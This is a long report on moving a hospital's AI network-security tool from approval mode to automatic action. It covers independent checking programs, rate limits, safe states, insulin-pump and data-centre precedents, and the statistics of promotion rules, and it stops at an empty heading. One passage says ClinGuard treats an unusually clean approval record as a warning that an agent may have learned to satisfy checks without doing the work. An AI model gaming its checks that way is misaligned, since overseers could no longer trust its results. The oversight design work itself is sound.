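The tool needs a limit on how many devices it can disconnect per hour and another on how many it can keep disconnected at once, because even five an hour adds up to 60 in a twelve-hour night. When it reaches either limit, it should stop disconnecting devices and phone someone. A low limit reduces the harm a faulty tool can do but also slows the response to a real outbreak, and no setting avoids both problems. The hospital can at least set a higher limit for office computers than for devices on wards.

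An automatic expiry ends an action after a set time unless a person renews it, which limits the harm if nobody reads the notice. It suits actions such as changing a fan speed, where returning to normal is usually safer than leaving the change in place. If the action was to disconnect an infected computer, reconnecting it would restart the attack, so the timer should trigger a phone call to an analyst instead.

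A separate program should check every command against the limits before any equipment receives it. As in approval mode, this program holds the password for the switches. It should be short enough for an engineer to read and test completely, and it should not depend on the tool's data. If the tool's inventory lists a pump as a printer and the checking program reads the same inventory, both will make the same mistake.

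Some checks can correct a command as well as block it. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for laboratories in which AI directs robots, borrows such a check from control theory. Engineers define a safety margin *h*, which is positive when conditions are safe and zero at the edge of danger. The check then requires that

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*γ* × *h*,

where *γ* is a constant that the engineers choose. Suppose the air pressure in an operating theatre must stay at least 5 pascals above the corridor's, to keep contaminated air out, and is now 15 above. The margin is 10. If *γ* is 0.1 per minute, the pressure may fall by at most 1 pascal a minute. When the margin has shrunk to 2, the pressure may fall by only 0.2 pascals a minute, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the tool orders a fan speed that would lower the pressure by 3 pascals a minute, the check substitutes the nearest speed that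 keeps to the rule.

The guarantee holds only if the pressure sensor works and the engineers know how the fans affect the pressure. The method also needs an action that can be adjusted by degrees. A device is either connected or disconnected, so a check on the network tool can only allow or block the disconnection.

Finally, the limits must define a safe state for when the tool or its sensors fail. *Safe-SDL* aborts a failed operation and rolls back to the earlier state, which works for a fan setting but not for a drug that is already in a patient's blood. Switching everything off can also be unsafe, so fans should return to a fixed schedule and an insulin pump to a preset background rate. The network tool should leave connections as they are and alert the security desk.

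### Why accuracy does not settle what to automate

An accurate tool may still need approval for some actions, and a mediocre one may not need it for others. The comparison is between acting at once and waiting for a person to decide. Let *p* again be the probability that the infection is real. Let *L* be the extra harm that an infection does while the tool waits, and let *E* be the harm that a mistaken action does before someone reverses it. If the reviewer would decide correctly, acting at once is better when

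*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *E*.

*L* measures urgency, and *E* measures how hard the action is to reverse. Suppose *L* is 10 and *E* is 0.1 for a printer. The tool should act at once even if it is only 5% sure, because 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 is more than 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. For a pump in use, suppose *L* is 1 and *E* is 50, mostly because of missed alarms. The tool should wait even if it is 98% sure. These numbers are invented, and there is less reason to wait for a reviewer who is careless. But a large improvement in accuracy would not change the decision for either device, while a faster way to restore the pump's alarms might change it for the pump.

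How quickly a hospital needs to contain a cyber incident depends on its severity. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, prepared the *Medical Device Cybersecurity Regional Incident Preparedness and Response Playbook* under contract with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. In the playbook's example table of severity levels, hospitals should contain an emergency as soon as possible, but have up to 24 hours after the loss of a major service and up to 72 hours for an incident that affects part of the organisation. A hospital with a day to contain an incident has ample time for a two-minute call to the ward. The playbook also describes a strategy in which defenders watch a suspected criminal and record what happens before intervening. They cannot use this strategy if a tool immediately disconnects every suspect device.

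### Limits for each kind of hospital device

The playbook lists questions for staff to ask before they contain an incident, such as whether a device can work safely off the network, whether there are spares without the same fault, and whether there are enough trained staff to work by hand, and for how long. A hospital can answer many of these in advance for each type of device. The table shows how the answers might become limits for the network tool.

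| Device | What the tool may do alone | What needs agreement | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office printer or computer | Disconnect it at once | Nothing | Its users at once; the security desk in a daily summary |
| Imaging system, such as a CT scanner | Restrict it to the image archive and the patient list | Full disconnection, from the radiographer in charge | Radiology and the security desk, by phone at once |
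| Spare infusion pump in a locked store | Disconnect it at once | Reconnection, from an equipment technician | The equipment store, before anyone issues the pump |
| Infusion pump in use | Nothing to the pump itself; it may disconnect an office computer that is attacking the pump | Any restriction, from the nurse and a security analyst | The ward, by phone at once |
| Ventilation controller for an operating theatre | Block remote logins from outside the hospital | Any other restriction, from the building engineer and the theatre manager | Both of them, by phone at once |

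Disconnecting the imaging system is riskier than disconnecting the printer but less risky than disconnecting the pump. Cutting it off completely could leave doctors waiting for a stroke patient's scan, but an infection could reach the archive if the system stays fully connected. Restricting its connections keeps the scanner working but leaves a path to the archive, so the analyst should treat the archive as exposed.

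Disconnecting the pump can be the right choice once the nurse has found a replacement or arranged to check the patient more often. *Securing Wireless Infusion Pumps in Healthcare Delivery Organizations* (O'Brien, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) explains that networked pumps exchange data with a pump server, including a drug library that contains dosing limits, and recommends dividing the network into segments. If the hospital has already put its pumps and their server on one segment, the tool can close the route between that segment and the office network without separating any pump from its server. The hospital should first check whether new orders for the pumps travel by that route.

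A hospital can apply these tiers only if it knows which device is which. MITRE recommends an inventory that records each device's location and whether it is in use, but calls this a goal that many hospitals can't yet reach. The playbook also advises hospitals to decide in advance who has authority to act and which conditions should trigger automatic action, since there may be no time to consult a chain of command during an incident. A senior manager should therefore sign the table before the tool goes live. Nurses and radiographers should help write it, because the security team will not know what a ward can do without.

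### Official guidance on AI that controls equipment

Ventilation, fire systems and door locks rely on operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved in the decision. It is firmer about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

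Where AI controls equipment, CISA recommends safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene. Operators should also set performance levels below which control returns to ordinary automation or manual operation. Logs should record the AI under its own identity so that investigators can distinguish its commands from those of staff and other machines.

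The guidance favors designs in which equipment sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent route back in. A monitor-only tool fits this design easily, but a tool that acts needs a route for its commands, which an attacker might also use. Moving a tool from monitoring to acting therefore adds a security risk even if every decision it makes is correct.

CISA's guidance gives slow computer responses as one reason for caution, because some equipment needs commands within strict time limits. In network security, the usual argument for automation is that people respond too slowly. There is less reason to let AI bypass the building engineer in hospital ventilation, because most of it doesn't need a decision within seconds and simple controllers already handle the parts that do. The guidance is voluntary and general, and its longest worked example is a system that predicts when a generator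 will need maintenance, so a hospital has to work out the limits for itself.

### Insulin pumps: the longest record

Automated insulin delivery systems have been given more authority in stages over more than a decade, with trials at each stage. People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages organs over years and can cause a dangerous crisis within days, while too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. An insulin pump delivers a slow background flow and larger doses at meals, and a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes.

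In 2009 the US charity JDRF, now Breakthrough T1D, issued a roadmap for automating these pumps. According to *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026), the early plan began with stopping insulin at low glucose, then added prediction, then automatic dosing with help from the user, and finally systems that need little help.

Early automated insulin pump systems could stop insulin for up to two hours when glucose fell below a threshold. In *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (2013), Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues randomly assigned 247 people who often had low glucose at night to a pump and sensor with or without the automatic stop. Over three months, the group with the stop had about 32% fewer night-time episodes, and their average long-term glucose did not rise measurably. All four severe episodes occurred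 in the group without the stop.

Automatically stopping insulin was a sensible place to begin because a needless stop is easier to correct than a needless dose. A two-hour stop raises glucose for a while, and the user can correct it with more insulin. Nobody can remove a dose once it has been given, although sugar can counteract it if the person notices in time.

The next systems stopped insulin when they forecast low glucose. Forlenza, Li and colleagues (2018) reported a trial of one such system in *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children With Type 1 Diabetes*. Each of 103 participants spent three weeks with the feature and three weeks without it, in random order. They spent a median of 2.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL with the feature and 3.2% without it. The pump now acted on a forecast that might be wrong, but its only permitted action was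 still to withhold insulin.

**Dosing with announced meals.** Hybrid systems also increase insulin by themselves, while the user announces meals. The FDA approved the first, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues assigned 112 people to a later hybrid system and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. The hybrid group's time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell, even though the system could increase insulin by itself.

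Some hybrid systems leave little for the user to decide. According to the FDA, the iLet pump's software determines all background and correction doses, and sets meal doses once the user announces a meal.

Meals are the hardest part of insulin dosing to automate when users don't announce them, because the system must infer them from rising glucose. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of meal-detection algorithms. The algorithms typically took 25 to 40 minutes to detect a meal, and injected insulin then needs more time to work. Median precision was 93%, so about one in 14 detected meals had not happened, and dosing for such a meal can push glucose too low. Much of this evidence comes from computer simulations.

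Patients were the first to use such systems in daily life, with software that they and their families had written and published. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) summarises preliminary results from CLOSE-IT, a trial of one of these programs in adults. Participants announced meals for 12 weeks, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to stop or continue for another 12. Time in range at the end was 66% for those who stopped and 69% for those who continued. After adjustment, it was 2.2 points lower for those who stopped (95% confidence interval, 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher), which met the trial's standard for treating stopping as no worse than continuing. The trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, whose smaller meals might have made the results look better.

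A commercial system showed a larger gap. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports the first human trial of Medtronic's Vivera algorithm, in which 24 adults tried three approaches to announcing meals for three weeks each. Time in range was 82.3% when they announced all meals, 73.8% when they announced none and 76.7% when they announced meals as they wished. Time below 54 mg/dL, a dangerous level, was 0.2% to 0.3% in all three periods. The participants already controlled their diabetes well, so the results may not apply to people who struggle to do so and would benefit most from announcing less.

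### Where insulin automation stood in 2026

In January 2026, no commercial system had clearance to run without meal announcements, according to Lal and colleagues. In October, a new roadmap set standards for fully closed-loop systems in type 1 diabetes. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes the roadmap's three classes, none of which can require users to announce meals or exercise. Glucose must stay between 70 and 140 mg/dL for more than 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the class, and below 54 mg/dL for less than 1% of the time. Trials must also show that the system reduces distress among people who start with high levels of it, without making others worse off.

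The lowest class corresponds roughly to 70% of time in the older, wider range. By that conversion, Vivera's 73.8% without announcements would just meet the glucose standard, and CLOSE-IT's 66% would just miss it. The roadmap grades systems by their results rather than their technology, an approach that would also suit hospital tools.

Makers are now running the larger trials. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reports that Medtronic has started a pivotal trial of Vivera, that Tandem planned to start one in 2026, and that Insulet aims to launch its system in 2028. Insulet is beginning with type 2 diabetes, in which many people still make some insulin and a system has more room for error. Insulet's trial will enrol up to 350 adults, according to Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D*. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop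 insulin delivery* describes a separate planned trial that will compare a fully closed-loop system with standard insulin treatment in 244 adults over 26 weeks.

*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports promising results from an earlier crossover trial in 26 adults on dialysis. They spent 52.8% of the time in the target glucose range with full automation, compared with 37.7% with conventional treatment. One severe episode of low glucose occurred during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running. Patients still need protection when automation stops, so the safe state needs as much testing as the algorithm.

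Makers have also extended existing systems to new groups of patients, with a separate trial for each group. The FDA cleared Sequel's twiist system for adults with insulin-treated type 2 diabetes in October 2026, after a 13-week trial of 307 people in which time in range rose from 57% to 73%. Tandem's Control-IQ+ gained US clearance for use in pregnancy with type 1 diabetes. The supporting trial found generally similar outcomes for newborns, but slightly more jaundice and more intensive care stays of over 24 hours in the automated group, according to Close Concerns' *Tandem’s Control-IQ+ becomes the first approved FDA-cleared AID system*.

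This history supports staging, but insulin delivery has advantages that hospital tools lack. A pump receives a new glucose reading every few minutes, so the effects of a poor dose soon appear in its data. The network tool gets no comparable signal when it disconnects a healthy device. The person wearing the pump also has a strong reason to pay attention, while the analyst who receives the network tool's notices may never see the affected ward.

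### Google's data-centre cooling

Google took a similar approach to cooling its data centres. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016) that its system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. At that stage the system made recommendations and operators carried them out. The operators learned from these recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but found that following them took too much effort.

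In 2018 Google gave the system direct control. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes how it works. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and discards any setting it is not confident enough about. It checks the remaining choices against limits the operators have set. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen commands against its own limits before carrying them out. Operators can take over at any time, and control then passes to conventional rules.

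The direct-control system's savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over some months as it gathered more data. DeepMind said it had kept the system within a narrower range of settings, accepting smaller savings for greater safety. The 30% is an average and the 40% was a reported maximum, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the narrower range reduced savings. All these figures come from DeepMind.

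DeepMind and Google later tried the approach in other buildings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two commercial sites. Former DeepMind engineers founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for data centres and industrial plants.

A hospital's building engineers could copy the two independent sets of limits and the return to conventional rules, but they could not assume the same margin for error. Computers in a data centre can often tolerate a brief temperature change or have their work moved elsewhere, whereas a brief loss of air pressure in an operating theatre can expose an open wound to contaminated air.

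### Notices that people can use

After an automatic action, a notice must give people the information they previously got from the approval request. It should state what the tool did, to which device and when, what no longer works, and what staff should do about it. A notice to radiology might read: "At 14:06 the security tool restricted CT scanner 2. It can scan and send images, but staff must enter new patients by hand. To request reversal, phone 4410." The security analyst must judge whether the action was right, so the analyst needs a different message that includes the suspicious traffic and the tool's confidence.

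The notice must also reach people when the action cuts off the ward's computers, so it cannot be sent only to those computers. MITRE recommends a regularly updated list with two ways to contact each person involved in a response, and a printed copy in case the network fails. The same list would work for the tool's notices.

A hospital should measure the full time a reversal takes. If staff take four minutes to see a notice, three to understand it, five to reach someone with authority and two to restore the connection, the reversal takes 14 minutes. That is acceptable for a device the ward can do without for an hour, but not for one it needs within ten minutes. Most of this delay comes from people, so a faster switch would barely help. Letting the ward restore a limited connection itself would remove the five-minute wait without fully reconnecting a device that may be infected. The tool must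 also leave the restored device connected for a set time, or it may disconnect it again on the same evidence.

Notices are less useful when people get too many of them. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from patient monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors sounded about 187 alarms per bed each day. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms that the researchers checked, 89% were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when they had recently had more alarms that needed no action.

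The same could happen at the security desk. If the tool disconnects 50 printers and office computers a day and restricts one scanner a week, an analyst who receives an identical message for each will see 350 routine notices for every important one. The tool should list routine actions in a daily summary and interrupt people only when they need to do something. An urgent notice should go to a second person if the first doesn't acknowledge it within a few minutes. The hospital can also test its notices by asking staff on the affected ward, an hour after an action, whether they knew about it.

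### Staff who no longer practise

People can reverse an action or take over from a failed tool only if they still know how to do the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled and leaves them the hardest cases. Suppose ten analysts handle 100 incidents a year between them. If a tool takes over 95, each analyst goes from ten incidents a year to one every two years, and that one is likely to be difficult.

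The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software at four Polish centres in the three months before and after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

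If the software caused that drop, a few months of routine use reduced the doctors' unaided detection rate by about a fifth. But the study did not assign examinations at random, and according to the review, a change in the patients, the season or some other trend could explain the result. The review found no other study with direct evidence of such skill loss.

A Norwegian trial, reported by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used the software, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software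 and was 36.3% after its removal. Their before-and-after difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors.

The Norwegian results make a loss as large as the Polish one seem less likely, at least after limited use. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, although the two studies counted different growths. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using the software completely, whereas the Polish doctors worked without it on some examinations while it remained in routine use elsewhere. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, too few to show much about each doctor.

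Colonoscopy software only points things out, and the doctor still does the examination. Staff who supervise a tool that acts are more like airline pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with various automatic systems switched off. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. An analyst may likewise remember how to disconnect a computer but be slow to work out which one to disconnect.

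Training should therefore include diagnosis as well as manual steps. CISA suggests teaching operators to check AI output against other sources, such as separate sensors or their own senses. A hospital could also return the tool to monitor-only mode for one staffed shift a month and have analysts handle incidents themselves. The tool would log the actions it would have taken, so the analysts could compare them with their own. Analysts would respond more slowly to a fast attack during that shift, so the hospital should keep automatic action on for office computers if it judges that risk too high.

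## How much evidence should move a tool up a stage, or back down

Before a hospital lets the network tool disconnect printers and office computers without approval, someone has to decide that its record in approval mode is good enough. Suppose the log shows no wrong disconnections out of 250, which is also the number of patients in the first phase of Utah's pilot. At 95% confidence, that record still cannot rule out an error rate of one in 84 actions.

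The result depends on what the hospital counts as a failure. Here, a failure is an action that an informed reviewer would have refused, such as disconnecting the pharmacy's only label printer during a drug round. The tool should disconnect printers on slight suspicion, so many of them will turn out to be healthy, and that alone doesn't make the disconnection a failure. The hospital should write down its definition before it starts counting.

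### What a clean record shows

Let *f* be the tool's true failure rate and *n* the number of independent cases. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If failures have occurred, the same method uses the chance of seeing that many or fewer.

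| Independent cases | Failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 1.2% |
| 250 | 1 | 1.9% |
| 250 | 2 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The tool's true failure rate may be much lower than the limit. One failure in 250 cases raises the limit by more than half, and the tool would then need about 150 more cases without a failure to bring the limit back to 1.2%.

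The same arithmetic applies to time. To show that a tool takes a wrong action less than once in a given period, a hospital needs about three such periods without one, however busy the tool is. Three weeks without a wrong printer disconnection are enough to show that they happen less than once a week. Showing that the tool wrongly disconnects a pump less than once in ten years would take thirty years at one hospital.

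### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but cases from network incidents rarely are. If the 250 disconnections came from 25 incidents, and the tool was right or wrong about each incident as a whole, then *n* is 25 and the limit is 11%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Counting each incident once, however many devices it involved, removes much of the problem.

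Errors that reviewers miss also distort the result. If reviewers catch only 60% of wrong actions, the upper limit on the error rate after 250 cases with no recorded errors is 2%, not 1.2%. The hospital can estimate the percentage that reviewers catch by planting errors.

A log can also be too coarse. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. They show that a log that doesn't distinguish between these failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. They also point out that a safe outcome after the car brakes doesn't prove that it needed to brake, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. An analyst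 has the same task when a tool disconnects a computer that never attacked anything. The hospital should therefore log needless actions and missed infections separately, with enough data to judge each case later.

Evidence is weaker if it comes from an earlier version of the tool, a different site or setting, or a time before the data drifted. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nobody can bound the harm from a bad repair. If a vendor updates the tool monthly and the hospital has 200 incidents a month, no version will reach a limit below 1.5% on its own record. Salako and Muhammad cite newer methods that carry over some evidence from before a change, if the assessor can justify assuming that the change was an improvement.

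### Looking until the result pleases

Suppose a hospital requires 250 clean cases in a row, and the team explains away each failure and restarts the count. A tool that is wrong 1.2% of the time has only a one in twenty chance of passing on the first attempt. With unlimited restarts it will eventually pass, after about 1,600 cases on average, and its final 250 cases will look just like those of a good tool.

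Sequential testing avoids this by setting rules in advance that allow for checking the results repeatedly. The best-known method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The operator picks an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, say 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. After each case, the operator divides the probability of the result at one rate by its probability at the other, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running score.

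With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the calculation reduces to a score that gains 1 point for each correct action and loses 254 for each wrong one. The tool passes at +326 and fails at −326, so a tool with a clean record passes after 326 cases. One wrong action raises that to 580 correct cases, and a tool with two wrong actions in roughly the first 180 cases fails. Staff can check the score daily without weakening the result.

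A fixed test of the same 1% limit would need 299 clean cases. Being able to check the results early and continue after a failure adds only 27 cases for a tool with no failures. The protection is lost if someone changes the rates partway through or reclassifies a failure after seeing its effect on the score.

### The case that testing alone is not enough

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, with far stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

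Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether engineers could fix faults as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

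Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no other information, the chance that a system survives a further time *t* after running without failure for a time *t*₀ is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After six months without a failure, the chance of another six is therefore one half. Test data from a military-style command and control system also showed diminishing returns, with the average time between failures growing less than fourfold as the amount of testing grew nearly twelvefold. Testers first find the faults that appear often, and the rest take longer and longer to find.

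In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

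These results do not rule out promoting the tool for printers, where a hospital does not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, but they do show that a clean log alone is not enough evidence for pumps in use.

### Replies to that case

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that assessors should combine operating experience with what they knew beforehand. For example, a self-driving car may contain a simple subsystem that brings it to a safe stop, and engineers can verify that subsystem by conventional methods. In a hospital, the counterpart is the short program that enforces the tool's operating limits.

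Littlewood and Strigini's formula can show how much such prior evidence contributes. In its simplest version, the observer adds a credit *b* to the clean time *t*₀, and the chance of surviving a further *t* becomes (*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*). If the observer needs even odds of surviving a million further hours but can test for only a thousand, the credit must supply the other 999,000. The test then adds almost nothing, and the argument depends on whether the credit was justified. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, defends the combined approach with the same reservation.

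Other proposals accept some uncertainty at launch and limit exposure while evidence accumulates. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, would allow a launch when expected safety is acceptable and the developer can rely on feedback to reduce the remaining uncertainty quickly. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes a related method, "confidence bootstrapping", which uses each stage of safe operation to justify the next. By the survival formula, an operator with no prior evidence who wants a 90% chance of a clean next stage can make that stage only a ninth as long as the clean record so far, so 900 clean actions justify 100 more. An operator with prior evidence can make the next stage longer.

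Limiting how much harm a tool's mistakes can do lowers the reliability that must be proved. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied to Kalra and Paddock that testers should count crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and air bags will still keep many crashes from being fatal. Counting crashes would require about a million miles of driving, which 100 cars could complete in a year. Bishop assumes that driverless cars would have no more deaths per crash than human drivers do. A hospital can justify a similar assumption more directly, because operating limits that keep the tool from controlling pumps also rule out the worst consequences of a mistake.

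Simulation can supply cases faster than real operation. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that makes one decision a day could meet even the aircraft standard after about 16 months of testing, if each simulated decision took a tenth of a second. Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers does so correctly. A hospital could replay 30,000 recorded incidents overnight, but analysts would need months to establish the correct responses.

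Comparing the tool with people can also reduce the evidence needed. If analysts disconnect the wrong device in 2% of cases, 149 cases without a failure are enough to show that the tool does better. The hospital needs more cases if the tool sometimes fails. For an 80% chance of showing that the tool beats the analysts, it needs about 1,000 cases if the tool's true failure rate is 1%, and nearly 30,000 if the rate is 1.8%. These figures assume that the hospital knows its analysts' error rate exactly, but few hospitals have measured it.

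Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. They accept that a system may enter service under a looser requirement, but they want the people in charge to present this openly as a decision about acceptable risk. This suits staged deployment well. A hospital can tolerate a 1% failure rate when the tool acts on printers, if it says so in writing and does not describe the tool as proven safe.

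### Three proposed rules

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer of fixed rules that checks an AI agent's proposed actions in hospital administration, such as sending a patient's referral to a nursing home. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes a scheme for robots in places such as care homes. The third rule comes from *Safe-SDL*, the framework for automated laboratories.

| | ClinGuard | ARC | Safe-SDL |
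|---|---|---|---|
| Authority applies to | One type of task, one version of the procedure, one hospital unit | One robot, one type of task, one site | The laboratory system's level of autonomy |
| Evidence for promotion | A few hundred cases as a working minimum for setting thresholds, then review | At least 400 supervised hours, with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours | Typically hundreds of operations without an incident |
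| Demotion | Automatic, after near misses, delays, unfair results or unusual patterns of agreement | Automatic suspension and a drop of one level when results fall short | Automatic, after an incident or a broken constraint |
| Way back | New review by clinicians after a threshold returns to silent operation | Not part of the published thresholds | Analysis of the cause and a check that the fix works |

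*Safe-SDL* presents hundreds of operations as enough to support safety claims statistically. Three hundred clean operations put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%, and nine hundred put it at about 0.33%. That may be adequate for moving liquids between tubes, but it is weak evidence of safety for a reaction that can overheat and injure someone. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean operations. The rule would be better if the required number depended on how much harm one failure could do.

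ARC sets a target of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, but its test is too short to show that a robot meets it. A robot can need one intervention in 400 hours and still pass. Even if it needed none, the upper confidence limit on its true rate would be 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the target. A robot whose true rate is 0.75 would pass about one time in five. Demonstrating the target rate would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention. Eide and Holt describe their thresholds as untested proposals and expect to revise them.

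The better idea in ARC is that authority lapses automatically. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it altogether. ARC also gives less authority to robots that learn on the job, because their earlier results came from a system that has since changed.

ClinGuard is more specific about where authority applies, which prevents good results in one unit from offsetting poor results in another. But this requires a lot of data. A hospital with five types of task and ten units would have 50 separate counts, and at 300 cases each it would need 15,000 cases for every new version. Small units might never qualify. They could use evidence from similar units as a prior credit, with a short local test to check that it is reasonable.

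Wu and colleagues also treat an unusually clean record as a possible warning. ClinGuard raises an alarm if the checking layer starts to approve every proposal when the rules haven't changed recently, because the agent may have learned to satisfy the checks without doing the work properly.

None of the three promotion rules has a record in live use. Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard on old and synthetic patient records. Its emergency stop took effect in under a millisecond, but no proposal passed every check, and its demotion triggers have never operated in live care. A planned trial at Duke University would move hospital units from silent operation to approval mode but would not test the step to automatic action. ARC is a proposal. *Safe-SDL* cites Osprey, a laboratory system in which people approve plans before any equipment moves, but Osprey is an example of approval mode, not promotion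 by a count. Insulin pumps and Google's cooling system reached automatic action in stages, but their developers relied on trials and engineering judgement, not a published count.

### A promotion rule for the network tool

A hospital that wants to move the network tool from approval mode to automatic action could adopt a rule like this one. The numbers are illustrative and assume about ten incidents a day.

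1. **Scope.** The rule covers one version of the tool at one site, and only printers and office computers outside clinical areas.
2. **Counting.** Each incident counts once. An analyst who did not approve the action checks every case within three days and records whether it was wrong.
3. **Reviewers.** Over the same period, the checking analysts must catch at least 90% of planted errors.
4. **Score.** Each correct case adds 1 point and each wrong case subtracts 254. The tool qualifies at +326. At −326 it returns to monitor-only mode. If it reaches neither after 1,000 cases, it stays in approval mode.
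5. **Time.** The test lasts at least eight weeks, including a full monthly maintenance cycle.
6. **Decision.** The head of information security decides and signs the result. The head of clinical engineering can refuse. Neither may delegate the decision to the vendor.

A tool with a clean record would reach +326 in about five weeks, so the eight-week minimum would often determine when it moves up a stage. A hospital with one incident a day would need nearly eleven months. It would do better to pool cases with similar hospitals or keep people approving the actions.

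Pumps in use need a different rule. The time formula shows that no practical test period could justify disconnecting them automatically, so a tool's good score on printers should not count towards allowing it.

### A running count for demotion

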